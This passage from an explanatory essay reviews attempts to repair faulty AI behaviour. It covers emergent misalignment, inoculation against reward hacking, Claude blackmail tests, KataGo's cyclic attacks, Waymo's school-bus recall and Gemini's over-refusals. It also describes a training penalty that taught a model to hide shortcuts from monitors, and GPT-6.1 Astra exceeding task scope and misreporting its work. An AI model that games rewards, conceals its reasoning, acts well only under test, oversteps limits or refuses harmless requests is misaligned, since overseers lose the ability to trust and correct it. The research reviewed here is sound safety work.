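One remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on sets of recipes in which 10%, 20% or 30% were poisonous. The fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. None of the models gave a misaligned answer to the standard questions, such as how to make money quickly. But after training on the 20% mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when the question was about making money in the maritime industry, 8.7% when the user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road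 trip, and 1.4% when the question was about guests at a seafood dinner. These three questions were selected from eight, so the results do not give the average effect.

The effect was much larger for insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it the same eight questions with and without a system prompt that told it to put its answer in a Python template.

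| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned, standard prompt | Misaligned, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | at most 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | at most 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | at most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | at most 2.1% | 43.3% |

Cutting the share of bad data from 90% to 20% hardly reduced GPT-4o's misconduct when the cue was present, and a mixture with only 5% insecure code still produced some misaligned answers. A developer using only the standard questions would not have noticed this. On some individual questions, misconduct peaked at an intermediate share of bad data, a pattern the average does not show.

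The other remedy is closer to a repair because it starts from a model that is already misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After 10,000 examples, almost no answers to the standard questions were misaligned. With the coding prompt, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%. GPT-4o without any of this training had a rate of zero.

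A small fault remains. With 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three training runs, 0.41% comes to at most about ten answers, and in the model that Dubiński and colleagues examined closely, these came from only two of the questions. The mixed models had rates above 20% under the same prompt. Good examples worked far better here when they came after the bad ones than when the two were mixed, although the experiments were not designed to compare the two arrangements. The researchers saw the same pattern with a different set of good examples and with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

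A developer would also have to think of the right cue. Dubiński and colleagues knew to try a Python template because they had chosen the faulty data themselves.

### How few good examples are enough

OpenAI researchers had earlier reported a much quicker repair. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

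These scores come from 44 prompts that might bring out misconduct, such as asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. In their main results, Wang and colleagues don't report testing whether the broad misconduct returns when prompts contain coding cues. They did find that the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. They suggest that examples from the original domain may undo more of the faulty training, while examples from other domains may mainly stop its effects from spreading.

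The two groups' findings are therefore compatible. Dubiński and colleagues repaired their models with general conversation, which, like health advice, comes from outside the faulty domain. Secure code might also remove the misconduct that coding cues bring back. Testing this would require training a model on insecure code, then on secure code, and asking it the broad questions with a coding prompt. Neither paper reports such a test among its main results.

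The speed of such repairs may partly reflect superficial features of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned even after a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. The experiments used one model and mostly one dataset, but they give a reason to match good and bad examples in length before concluding that a model has learned better conduct.

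### Inoculation prompting

A developer who can't remove bad examples from the training data can try to limit what the model learns from them. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training that requests or permits the bad behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad examples, training on them should change the model's general behaviour less. This is more prevention than repair, but a developer can use it to retrain a faulty model from an earlier version.

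Inoculation has worked well against the effects of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Models that learn to cheat this way can become broadly misaligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that inoculation reduced this misalignment by 75% to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Anthropic has since used the method to train Claude models that it has released.

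*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) confirmed the effect of inoculation with Llama-3.3-70B. The model was rewarded for passing deliberately wrong tests on 103 coding problems, which taught it to cheat. Without inoculation, it also became more misaligned in other tasks. When it was inoculated with a prompt that described cheating as acceptable, it still cheated but was about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in a similar experiment, so the result may depend on the model or the tasks.

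Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same permission beforehand, by training it on 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good conduct. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them. The model's stated views were evidently a poor predictor of how later training would affect it.

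The main weakness of inoculation is that the training prompt can still trigger the bad behaviour. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated almost every time with that prompt and almost never without it. Inoculation therefore succeeds only if nothing in ordinary use resembles the training prompt.

Dubiński and colleagues found that a prompt can bring back misbehaviour even if it only slightly resembles the one used in training. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt describing it as a malicious, evil assistant. The model later gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts, including one that described it as truth-seeking. In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used the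 same format as those examples. Inoculation with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying almost eliminated this when there was no system prompt, but the rate was close to 100% when the instruction was present. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many runs.

These results varied a good deal. A different inoculation prompt for the same data suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts revived it. Training a model on its own answers instead of another model's also helped. In an experiment with deliberately false trivia answers, this reduced the share of GPT-4.1's answers that were misaligned from 21.6% to 11.6% under the exact training prompt, and to zero under similar prompts.

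Including written reasoning in the training examples lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning supplies a harmless explanation for each false answer. But when they deleted the reasoning and kept only the answers that followed it, the rate rose only to 6.3%, so something other than the text of the reasoning must account for much of the effect.

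Both conditions are closer to Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where models also learn from their own outputs and reason in writing. These two features could partly explain why inoculation worked so well in Anthropic's experiments, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tried to make the training prompt impossible to type. They first tested a version of inoculation that mixes in clean examples under other prompts. In the tests that could show an effect, typing the training prompt brought misalignment back in 12% to 32% of answers. They then replaced the English prompt with a new token and removed that token from the model before use. Typing the English prompt then produced misaligned answers at most 8% of the time, and for Qwen models trained on reckless sports advice the rate fell from 32% to 0.1%.

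The invented token weakened a harmless habit that training was meant to teach OLMo, one of the three models, and the method did not work against flattery or harassment. Africa and Holmes conclude that the token hides the harmful behaviour without deleting it.

Some of inoculation's apparent success on ordinary prompts may come from the mere difference between training and test prompts, so experiments need to control for it. Riché and Warncke point out in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) that any fixed prompt during training, even an arbitrary one, can stop a learned trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. They found that rewording the prompt across examples reduced this effect and helped wanted traits carry over, but more unwanted traits carried over too.

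### Why corrected misconduct returns

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original blackmail to a gap in the model's safety training. Anthropic had trained Claude 4 on safety examples that were nearly all chats in which the AI used no tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar agent task the model fell back on patterns from its original training text, which includes science fiction about rebellious AIs. Adding tool descriptions to the chat examples made misconduct in the agent tests fall somewhat faster, even though the tools were useless in those chats. Misconduct also continued to fall during later reinforcement learning, which is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning had been rewarding it.

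The experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues fits this account. They gave safety training on chat-like prompts to models that had learned reward hacking. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment then disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests with agent tasks.

But a shortage of agent examples can't be the whole explanation. Training on the advice data of Kutasov and colleagues nearly eliminated misconduct in agent tasks, even though that data also consisted of chats without tools. The lack of difficult ethical choices in the old chat data may have mattered more than the lack of tools. If so, developers should vary the problems in the training examples at least as much as the format.

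Dubiński and colleagues suggest instead that faulty training changes a model's general tendencies and also creates tendencies tied to particular features of the prompt, such as a code template. Good examples without those features correct the general tendencies but may not correct the prompt-specific ones. The first-order rule predicts this, since a training step mainly affects inputs that the network processes much like the training example. Their explanation also accounts for why a coding cue brings back harmful advice and deceit on any topic, not just insecure code, since the cue seems to switch on a whole persona.

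Wang and colleagues found an internal feature in GPT-4o that may correspond to such a persona. It responds to text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. When 5% of the training data was insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues could still bring out misconduct with a coding prompt. Measuring the feature and the effect of the coding prompt in the same model would show whether the two are connected.

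A persona tied to cues is a less convincing explanation for the failures Lynch and colleagues found, because nobody has identified faulty training data that resembles those scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 did misbehave more often when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good conduct was partly tied to one character, whereas in the insecure-code case the misconduct depended on a cue.

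A model might also learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them. Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers suppressed the internal signs that Sonnet 4.5 had recognised a test. Its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, so some of its good behaviour probably depended on that recognition. The suppression may have been incomplete, which would make the true effect larger, or it may have disturbed the model in other ways.

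Memorising the test probably does not explain why the advice data worked. Those conversations hardly resemble the blackmail dilemmas, and Sonnet 4 had finished its initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail test. Memorisation more plausibly explains the near-perfect score of Sonnet 4.5, which had practised on thousands of similar dilemmas and still misbehaved in situations far from the test.

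## Tests in which an opponent searches for remaining failures

Lynch and colleagues looked for misconduct by adjusting scenarios until some model failed. Other researchers automate this kind of search by training or optimising an opponent to find inputs that still make a repaired network fail.

A fixed test set gives an average error rate. For a classifier f, it is the average of ℓ(f(x), y), which is 0 if f gives input x its correct label y and 1 otherwise. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define the adversarial error rate as the average over x of

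max ℓ(f(x + r), y), over all r in S,

where S is the set of changes that the opponent may make. Suppose one in every 1,000 allowed changes to each picture fools a network. Random changes then give an error rate of 0.1%, but an opponent that always finds the bad change gives a rate of 100%.

An attack can prove that a failure exists but not that none remain, because the opponent may have searched badly. A provable repair, by contrast, is guaranteed to hold for every input in its stated region.

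### The first patch in Go

The most thorough tests of this kind use Go, a game in which two players place stones on a 19×19 grid, capture each other's stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. KataGo is an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores the promising moves. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

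Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to play against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Their first opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The opponent then passed too, ending the game while its stray stones kept KataGo from scoring most of the board.

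Wang and colleagues patched KataGo with a rule that forbids it to pass while passing could still change the result. The patched program was only slightly weaker, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the original. They then trained a new opponent against the patched program. This opponent won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. They estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that level of search.

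Instead of using the passing trick, the new opponent induced KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captured the whole ring. This is called the cyclic attack. The opponent also beat the unpatched KataGo, winning 72% of games even when KataGo used ten million visits, so the patch did not create the weakness. The opponent was not good at Go in general, since most amateurs can beat it.

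### Training against the cyclic attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of the program's practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from hand-made positions based on the attack. The repair did well on a fixed test, in which the May 2023 network beat the original cyclic opponent in 94.1% of 2,000 games without any search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But when Wang and colleagues trained that opponent further against the new network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

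Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. The table gives the compute used to train each opponent as a share of the compute used to train the defended program. Each opponent's total includes the training of any earlier opponent it started from.

| Defence | Attack | Visits | Opponent's wins | Opponent's cost |
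|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
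| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Cyclic, small inner group | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Cyclic, small inner group | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Cyclic, "atari" | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, crowded board | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The amount of training the opponent receives matters because a program wins about half its games against a copy of itself. An opponent with as much training as the program could therefore win 50% of its games without exploiting any particular weakness.

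Adapting an old attack took much less computing than it appears from the table. Training the opponent that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor), but 3,378 of those had gone into the earlier opponent it started from. The adaptation took the other 293, or 0.7% of the computing used to train the defended network. By then, Wu had also added positions from both attacks on the December network.

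For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an opponent and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself. With enough search, each new version usually beat all the earlier opponents, but the final opponent still won 42% of games against the final version at 65,536 visits.

The nine rounds did make some attacks harder. The "atari" opponent, named after its habit of leaving stones open to immediate capture, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, the repair made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original version beat the repaired one in 66% of games.

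These rounds also show how a weak attack can make a repair look better than it is. Three of the repaired versions seemed fairly safe because the opponents trained against them won relatively few games. The final opponent beat all three, so Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier opponents had got stuck during training. Training opponents to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences against known ones.

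The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network. KataGo's network mostly combined information from neighbouring points, which might explain why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, in which every point can use information directly from every other, but it also lost to a cyclic attack. Even the original opponent, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Adapting the opponent took about 409 GPU-days of computing, compared with 563 for training the transformer. The relative figure in the table is high because the transformer had little training.

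Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had a more encouraging result from mixing the two types of layer. In 720 games from 24 openings that already contained rings, their mixed network lost to the original cyclic opponent 23.9% of the time, compared with 70.4% for a network without transformer layers. But they did not train a new opponent against the mixed network. The May 2023 version of KataGo also did well against the original opponent, but then lost nearly half its games to an adapted one.

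### How similar the new attacks were

Nearly all the successful attacks were cyclic. They differed in the size and shape of the ring and in the stones inside it. A human can defend against these variations in much the same way, by capturing the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur can do this virtually every time.

Wu explains the difference in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (March 2026). A group of stones is safe if it encloses two "eyes", empty points that the opponent can never fill. Players usually judge whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is normally false, but this rule can fail for a group that forms a ring. Wu suggests that the network relies on similar patterns, which work for ordinary groups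 but fail for rings because rings are rare in its training games.

More examples have limited benefit because there are so many kinds of ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the experiments by Tseng and colleagues, Wu lists some of the features that vary, such as the size of the ring, the kind of eye it has, and whether the group inside is alive. Each opponent probably finds and exploits one or two weak combinations, leaving many others undiscovered. If so, an opponent's success shows that the repair is incomplete but gives little idea of how much remains to be fixed.

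The "gift" attack exploited a different fault. KataGo let the opponent capture two stones, apparently because it evaluated the position as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal. Wu found that the network's predictions for these positions did not change when that rule changed. Similar shapes are usually harmless in ordinary games, so the network may have learned to treat them as safe. If so, the weakness probably came from ordinary training rather than from the repair for cyclic attacks.

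### Failures in ordinary games

An opponent that wins 75% of its games against KataGo wins them by steering every game towards a weakness. Its win rate therefore does not measure how often KataGo would make the same mistake against someone playing normally.

KataGo's results in ordinary play are very different. Before a match against KataGo in July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, said that humans cannot beat AI in an even game (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 18 points, and lost the first game but won the next two. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he won the deciding game by concentrating on territory, but was still not confident that he could beat KataGo consistently with that advantage.

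Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, although the underlying problem remains unsolved. This is useful evidence about known positions, but it doesn't show how often KataGo still fails. To estimate that, researchers would have to take a random sample of ordinary games and check KataGo's judgement whenever a ring appeared.

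Even that rate could change once people learn about a weakness. Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert could reproduce several of the attacks on defended programs. In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can beat the strongest Go programs by playing confusing, apparently foolish moves, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His claim was not tested under controlled conditions, and it is unclear from the report whether he meant KataGo or, if so, which version.

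In summer 2026, KataGo gained a stronger network based on transformers, which makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*. Tseng and colleagues tested older networks, so their results do not show how vulnerable the new one is. They do show that using a transformer is not enough to remove the weakness.

### Image classifiers and other kinds of change

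Developers can train an image classifier against an opponent too. At each training step, an attack searches for the most damaging allowed change to a picture, and the classifier learns from the altered picture. Tramèr and Boneh tested whether this protects against kinds of change that were not used in training. They used small colour photographs in ten classes and three kinds of change:

- spread-out noise, which alters every pixel by at most 1.6% of the brightness range
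- concentrated noise, which limits the total change but can alter a few pixels a lot
- rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels.

The table gives accuracy under attack. Some figures are approximate because they come from reported averages.

| Trained against | Spread-out noise | Concentrated noise | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 5.9% |
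| Spread-out noise | 71.0% | about 19% | about 9% |
| Concentrated noise | 53.4% | about 66% | – |
| Rotation and shift | 0% | – | about 83% |

Protection carried over fairly well from concentrated noise to spread-out noise, but much less in the other direction. Training against rotations gave no protection against spread-out noise.

Training on two kinds of change at once worked better, though the repair covered each kind separately but not all their mixtures. When the opponent could choose between spread-out noise and rotation for each picture, a classifier trained on both was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 8.7% for one trained on spread-out noise alone. The accuracy of the classifier trained on both fell to 56.0% when the opponent could combine weaker versions of the two changes.

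Tramèr and Boneh also prove that such a conflict can be unavoidable. In their artificial task, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and thousands of weak features are each slightly correlated with it. With 10,000 weak features, each might average 0.02 for one label and −0.02 for the other. Spread-out noise of 0.04 per feature can reverse all the weak features while barely affecting the strong one, so a classifier that relies on the weak features fails. Concentrated noise with a total size of 2 can reverse the strong feature or only 50 of the weak ones, so a classifier that relies on the strong feature fails. They prove that no classifier for this task can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks. The drop in accuracy suggests a milder version of the same conflict in real photographs, though these need not have the same structure as the artificial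 task.

The result of such a test also depends on the strength of the attack. Tramèr and Boneh trained a classifier of handwritten digits to resist three kinds of noise, using attacks that follow gradients. The classifier appeared robust to all three, but its accuracy fell to about 50% when they added attacks that need no gradients. Its first layer had learned to output zero for faint pixels. Small changes to those pixels had no effect, so the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow, but larger changes could still fool the classifier.

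These experiments date from 2019, so their accuracies are a poor guide to current classifiers. But they show that resistance to one kind of attack does not always carry over to another, and that a test using only the attack from training can miss this.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The cyclic attacks resemble a pattern that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and others expect in AI systems with harmful goals. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI that chooses the option X that scores highest on its goal U. Its developers dislike X, so they add a penalty P that rules it out. The AI now maximises U − P, and its best remaining option may be very similar to X but not covered by the penalty.

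Suppose an AI has the goal of making people happy and plans to give them heroin. Its developers penalise heroin, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise every known drug, and it starts designing a new one. They forbid it from administering any drugs, and it plans to pay humans to do so. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* notes that the forbidden behaviour probably scored highly on the AI's goal, and that similar options are likely to score highly too.

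The argument holds only if the AI searches for options that serve its goal, there are too many options for anyone to list, and the developers cannot specify exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses, for example, has few options, and banning the centre square leaves no other square that is almost equivalent to it.

The Go experiments support part of this argument. The rule against early passing dealt with a single, well-defined move, and it stopped the passing attack completely. The next opponent had to find a quite different attack. Rings come in too many forms to list, and training on some of them left the network vulnerable to similar ones. Most new opponents began as versions of an older cyclic one, which may have kept their attacks similar to its own. But the "atari" opponent started from an early version that did not use rings, and it still developed a cyclic attack.

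In these experiments, however, the opponent, not KataGo, searched for a way around the repair. KataGo played to win throughout, as its developer intended, and lost because it misjudged positions. The results therefore show that a search can find gaps near a patch, but not that a repaired AI would look for such gaps itself.

Shen's experiment with rewards, described earlier, is closer to the case Arbital describes. A penalty introduced late removed only some of the rule-breaking, but one present from the start mostly prevented it, including on unseen tasks, so a penalty does not always leave the underlying tendency in place.

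In the comments on the Arbital page, a reader named Paul agrees that adding penalties to a badly chosen goal would fail, but doubts that sensible developers would build advanced AI that way. The reply is that other designs may also end up searching for the highest-scoring option, which would bring the problem back.

Another objection is that training can change the goal itself. Fine-tuning alters the weights that produce a model's choices, so it need not work like a penalty added to a fixed goal. Training with Kutasov and colleagues' advice data or with Jagadeesh and colleagues' rewards improved behaviour in situations quite unlike the training examples, which gives this objection some support.

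Such results make it less likely that every repair just shifts misconduct to situations the repair didn't cover. They do not show that the model's goal has changed, since a model can behave well on broad tests and still misbehave when a prompt contains cues from its faulty training. The evidence is also weaker than that from Go, because the reported gains were measured on fixed tests rather than against an opponent trained against the repaired model.

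## Records of repairs to systems in use

A system in use receives inputs that no tester chose, so records kept after a repair can reveal failures that benchmarks miss. But other conditions change at the same time as the repair, and the public usually sees only what the developer or a regulator publishes.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the signals go off. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis slowed or stopped for such buses but then drove past them. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the fault affected software from the release of 20 August 2025 until that of 5 November. The starting date suggests that an earlier update introduced it.

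Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, that every affected car had the corrected software by 17 November. In December it filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The reports describe the repair as a software update, which could mean a retrained network, a changed rule or both.

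Violations continued after the update. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 by late November. The district's lawyer, quoted by GovTech, wrote that five of them came after Waymo gave assurances in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still running the old software, so they are weak evidence against the new version. Later violations are stronger evidence. In January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four since the update. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) gives the district's total as 24 by mid-January. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving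 cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025).

The violation of 12 January did not follow the original pattern. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a human remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The decisive error was therefore the assistant's. Improving the software's recognition of the bus and its signals would not have prevented the violation unless the software could also overrule the assistant.

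Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo says its cars handle school buses better than human drivers do, and in its statement to CBS News it cited more than 10,000 human violations a year in Austin. Human drivers also encounter far more school buses, so a fair comparison needs the number of encounters for each group. Waymo said its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week nationally, but gave no figure for Austin.

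On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the repair had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to the agency's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total is not public, but the Austin figures allow a rough lower bound. Austin recorded at least 14 violations before Waymo's letter. If NHTSA counted all of them, at least 15 incidents must have happened after the update. Austin recorded ten between the letter and mid-January, so at least five others must have happened later or in other cities.

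This shows that the repair was incomplete, but the update may still have helped. The faulty software ran for about three months before the update, while the period afterwards could be up to a year. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the three months before and 30 in the twelve months after. Then 60% of the incidents happened after the update, even though the monthly rate fell from 6.7 to 2.5. Changes in the number of cars, the school calendar and how closely people watched Waymos near buses would also affect the comparison.

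The query is still open and NHTSA has not reached a finding. Bot Mutiny reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. If so, later changes may have fixed more of the problem. According to The Independent, Waymo had met the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", which could have helped the software handle more kinds of buses correctly. But a citation requires somebody to notice the violation, and part of the period since March fell in the school holidays. The published counts also cover only illegal passing, so they don't measure whether the updated cars stop needlessly for buses with their signals off.

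### Gemini's pictures of people

Waymo's repair missed some cases it should have covered, whereas a repair to Google's Gemini image generator affected cases it should not have. Image generators often draw mostly one kind of person when a prompt could describe anyone, so Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. In February 2024, three weeks after launch, Google paused all image generation of people.

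Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, apologised in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* for inaccurate and sometimes offensive pictures. Businessworld quotes the two causes he gave: the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had become far more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless prompts entirely.

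The correction evidently affected both prompts such as "a doctor", which leave the person's appearance open, and prompts for pictures of people from a particular historical group, where appearance is constrained. This resembles over-reach in fact editing. The refusals are a different side effect, because a model that refuses a harmless request has lost an ability it should have kept.

Raghavan's explanation is plausible but includes no rates from before and after the tuning, so nobody can use it to calculate how many prompts improved, how many got worse, or how much of the over-caution came from this tuning rather than from other safety measures. The pause was itself a crude repair, because it stopped correct pictures of people along with the wrong ones.

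### A penalty that hid shortcuts

A fault in a model's conduct is harder to see than the faults in Gemini's pictures, and developers often look for signs of it in the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that penalised a model for taking shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of solving the problem. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the reasoning discussed fell by 61%, while the share taken without any mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

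Whether the model took fewer shortcuts overall depends on what those percentages are shares of. If they are shares of all shortcuts, counted over the same number of tasks, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took before the penalty, it took about 54 afterwards. The number it mentioned fell from about 89 to 35, while the number it left out rose by about three quarters, from 11 to 20. If the percentages are shares of all tasks, unmentioned shortcuts rose by 25 points, and the total fell only if the model had mentioned taking shortcuts in more than 41% of tasks before the penalty. In either case, a monitor that read only the reasoning would have recorded a 61% improvement.

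Training acts on what the penalty measures, so a fault can remain after its visible sign disappears. In the made-up example below, a shortcut earns a reward of 1, while an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average because it sometimes fails. A shortcut the model doesn't mention earns slightly less than one it does, because writing out a plan helps the model carry it out. The penalty is 0.5.

| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty on the reasoning | Penalty on the shortcut itself |
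|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shortcut, openly discussed | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

When the penalty applies to the reasoning, the model gets the most reward by taking the shortcut and not mentioning it. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behaviour was rewarded most. Honesty gets the most reward only when the penalty applies to the shortcut itself, which requires detecting shortcuts from the model's actions, for example by inspecting the code it submits.

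Open models have shown a similar pattern with a different penalty. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models learned to cheat for reward during training. Some runs included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from writing text that was improbable before the training. The models in those runs still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A reader's comment on *Preliminary investigation*, a post about these penalties, gives an explanation like the one in the table: the penalty is probably larger for reasoning that openly plans to cheat than for reasoning that misdescribes what the model does.

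Google gave its accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had warned of the same danger in 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Once training has acted on the reasoning, clean reasoning is no longer independent evidence of good conduct. This problem is related to testing a repair on its own repair set.

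### GPT-6.2 and unmentioned obstacles

In September 2026, before its GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model went beyond the scope of its tasks without asking in internal tests and did not always report accurately what it had done, according to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the cause, keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour.

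GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol came out in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares them with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model the company had released. The new models scored about the same on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work. For example, a model might fail to find one of three files and deliver a report based on the other two without mentioning the gap. The new models therefore improved on GPT-6 Astra in their conduct, one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but their reporting was worse in some respects. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it does not show how far the new training changed the faults of the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

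OpenAI then added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, and reports that they substantially reduced the omissions. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison between releases, because a tester can run the same model with and without the instructions. But the repair works only where the instructions are present, so someone who uses the same weights outside Codex doesn't get it.

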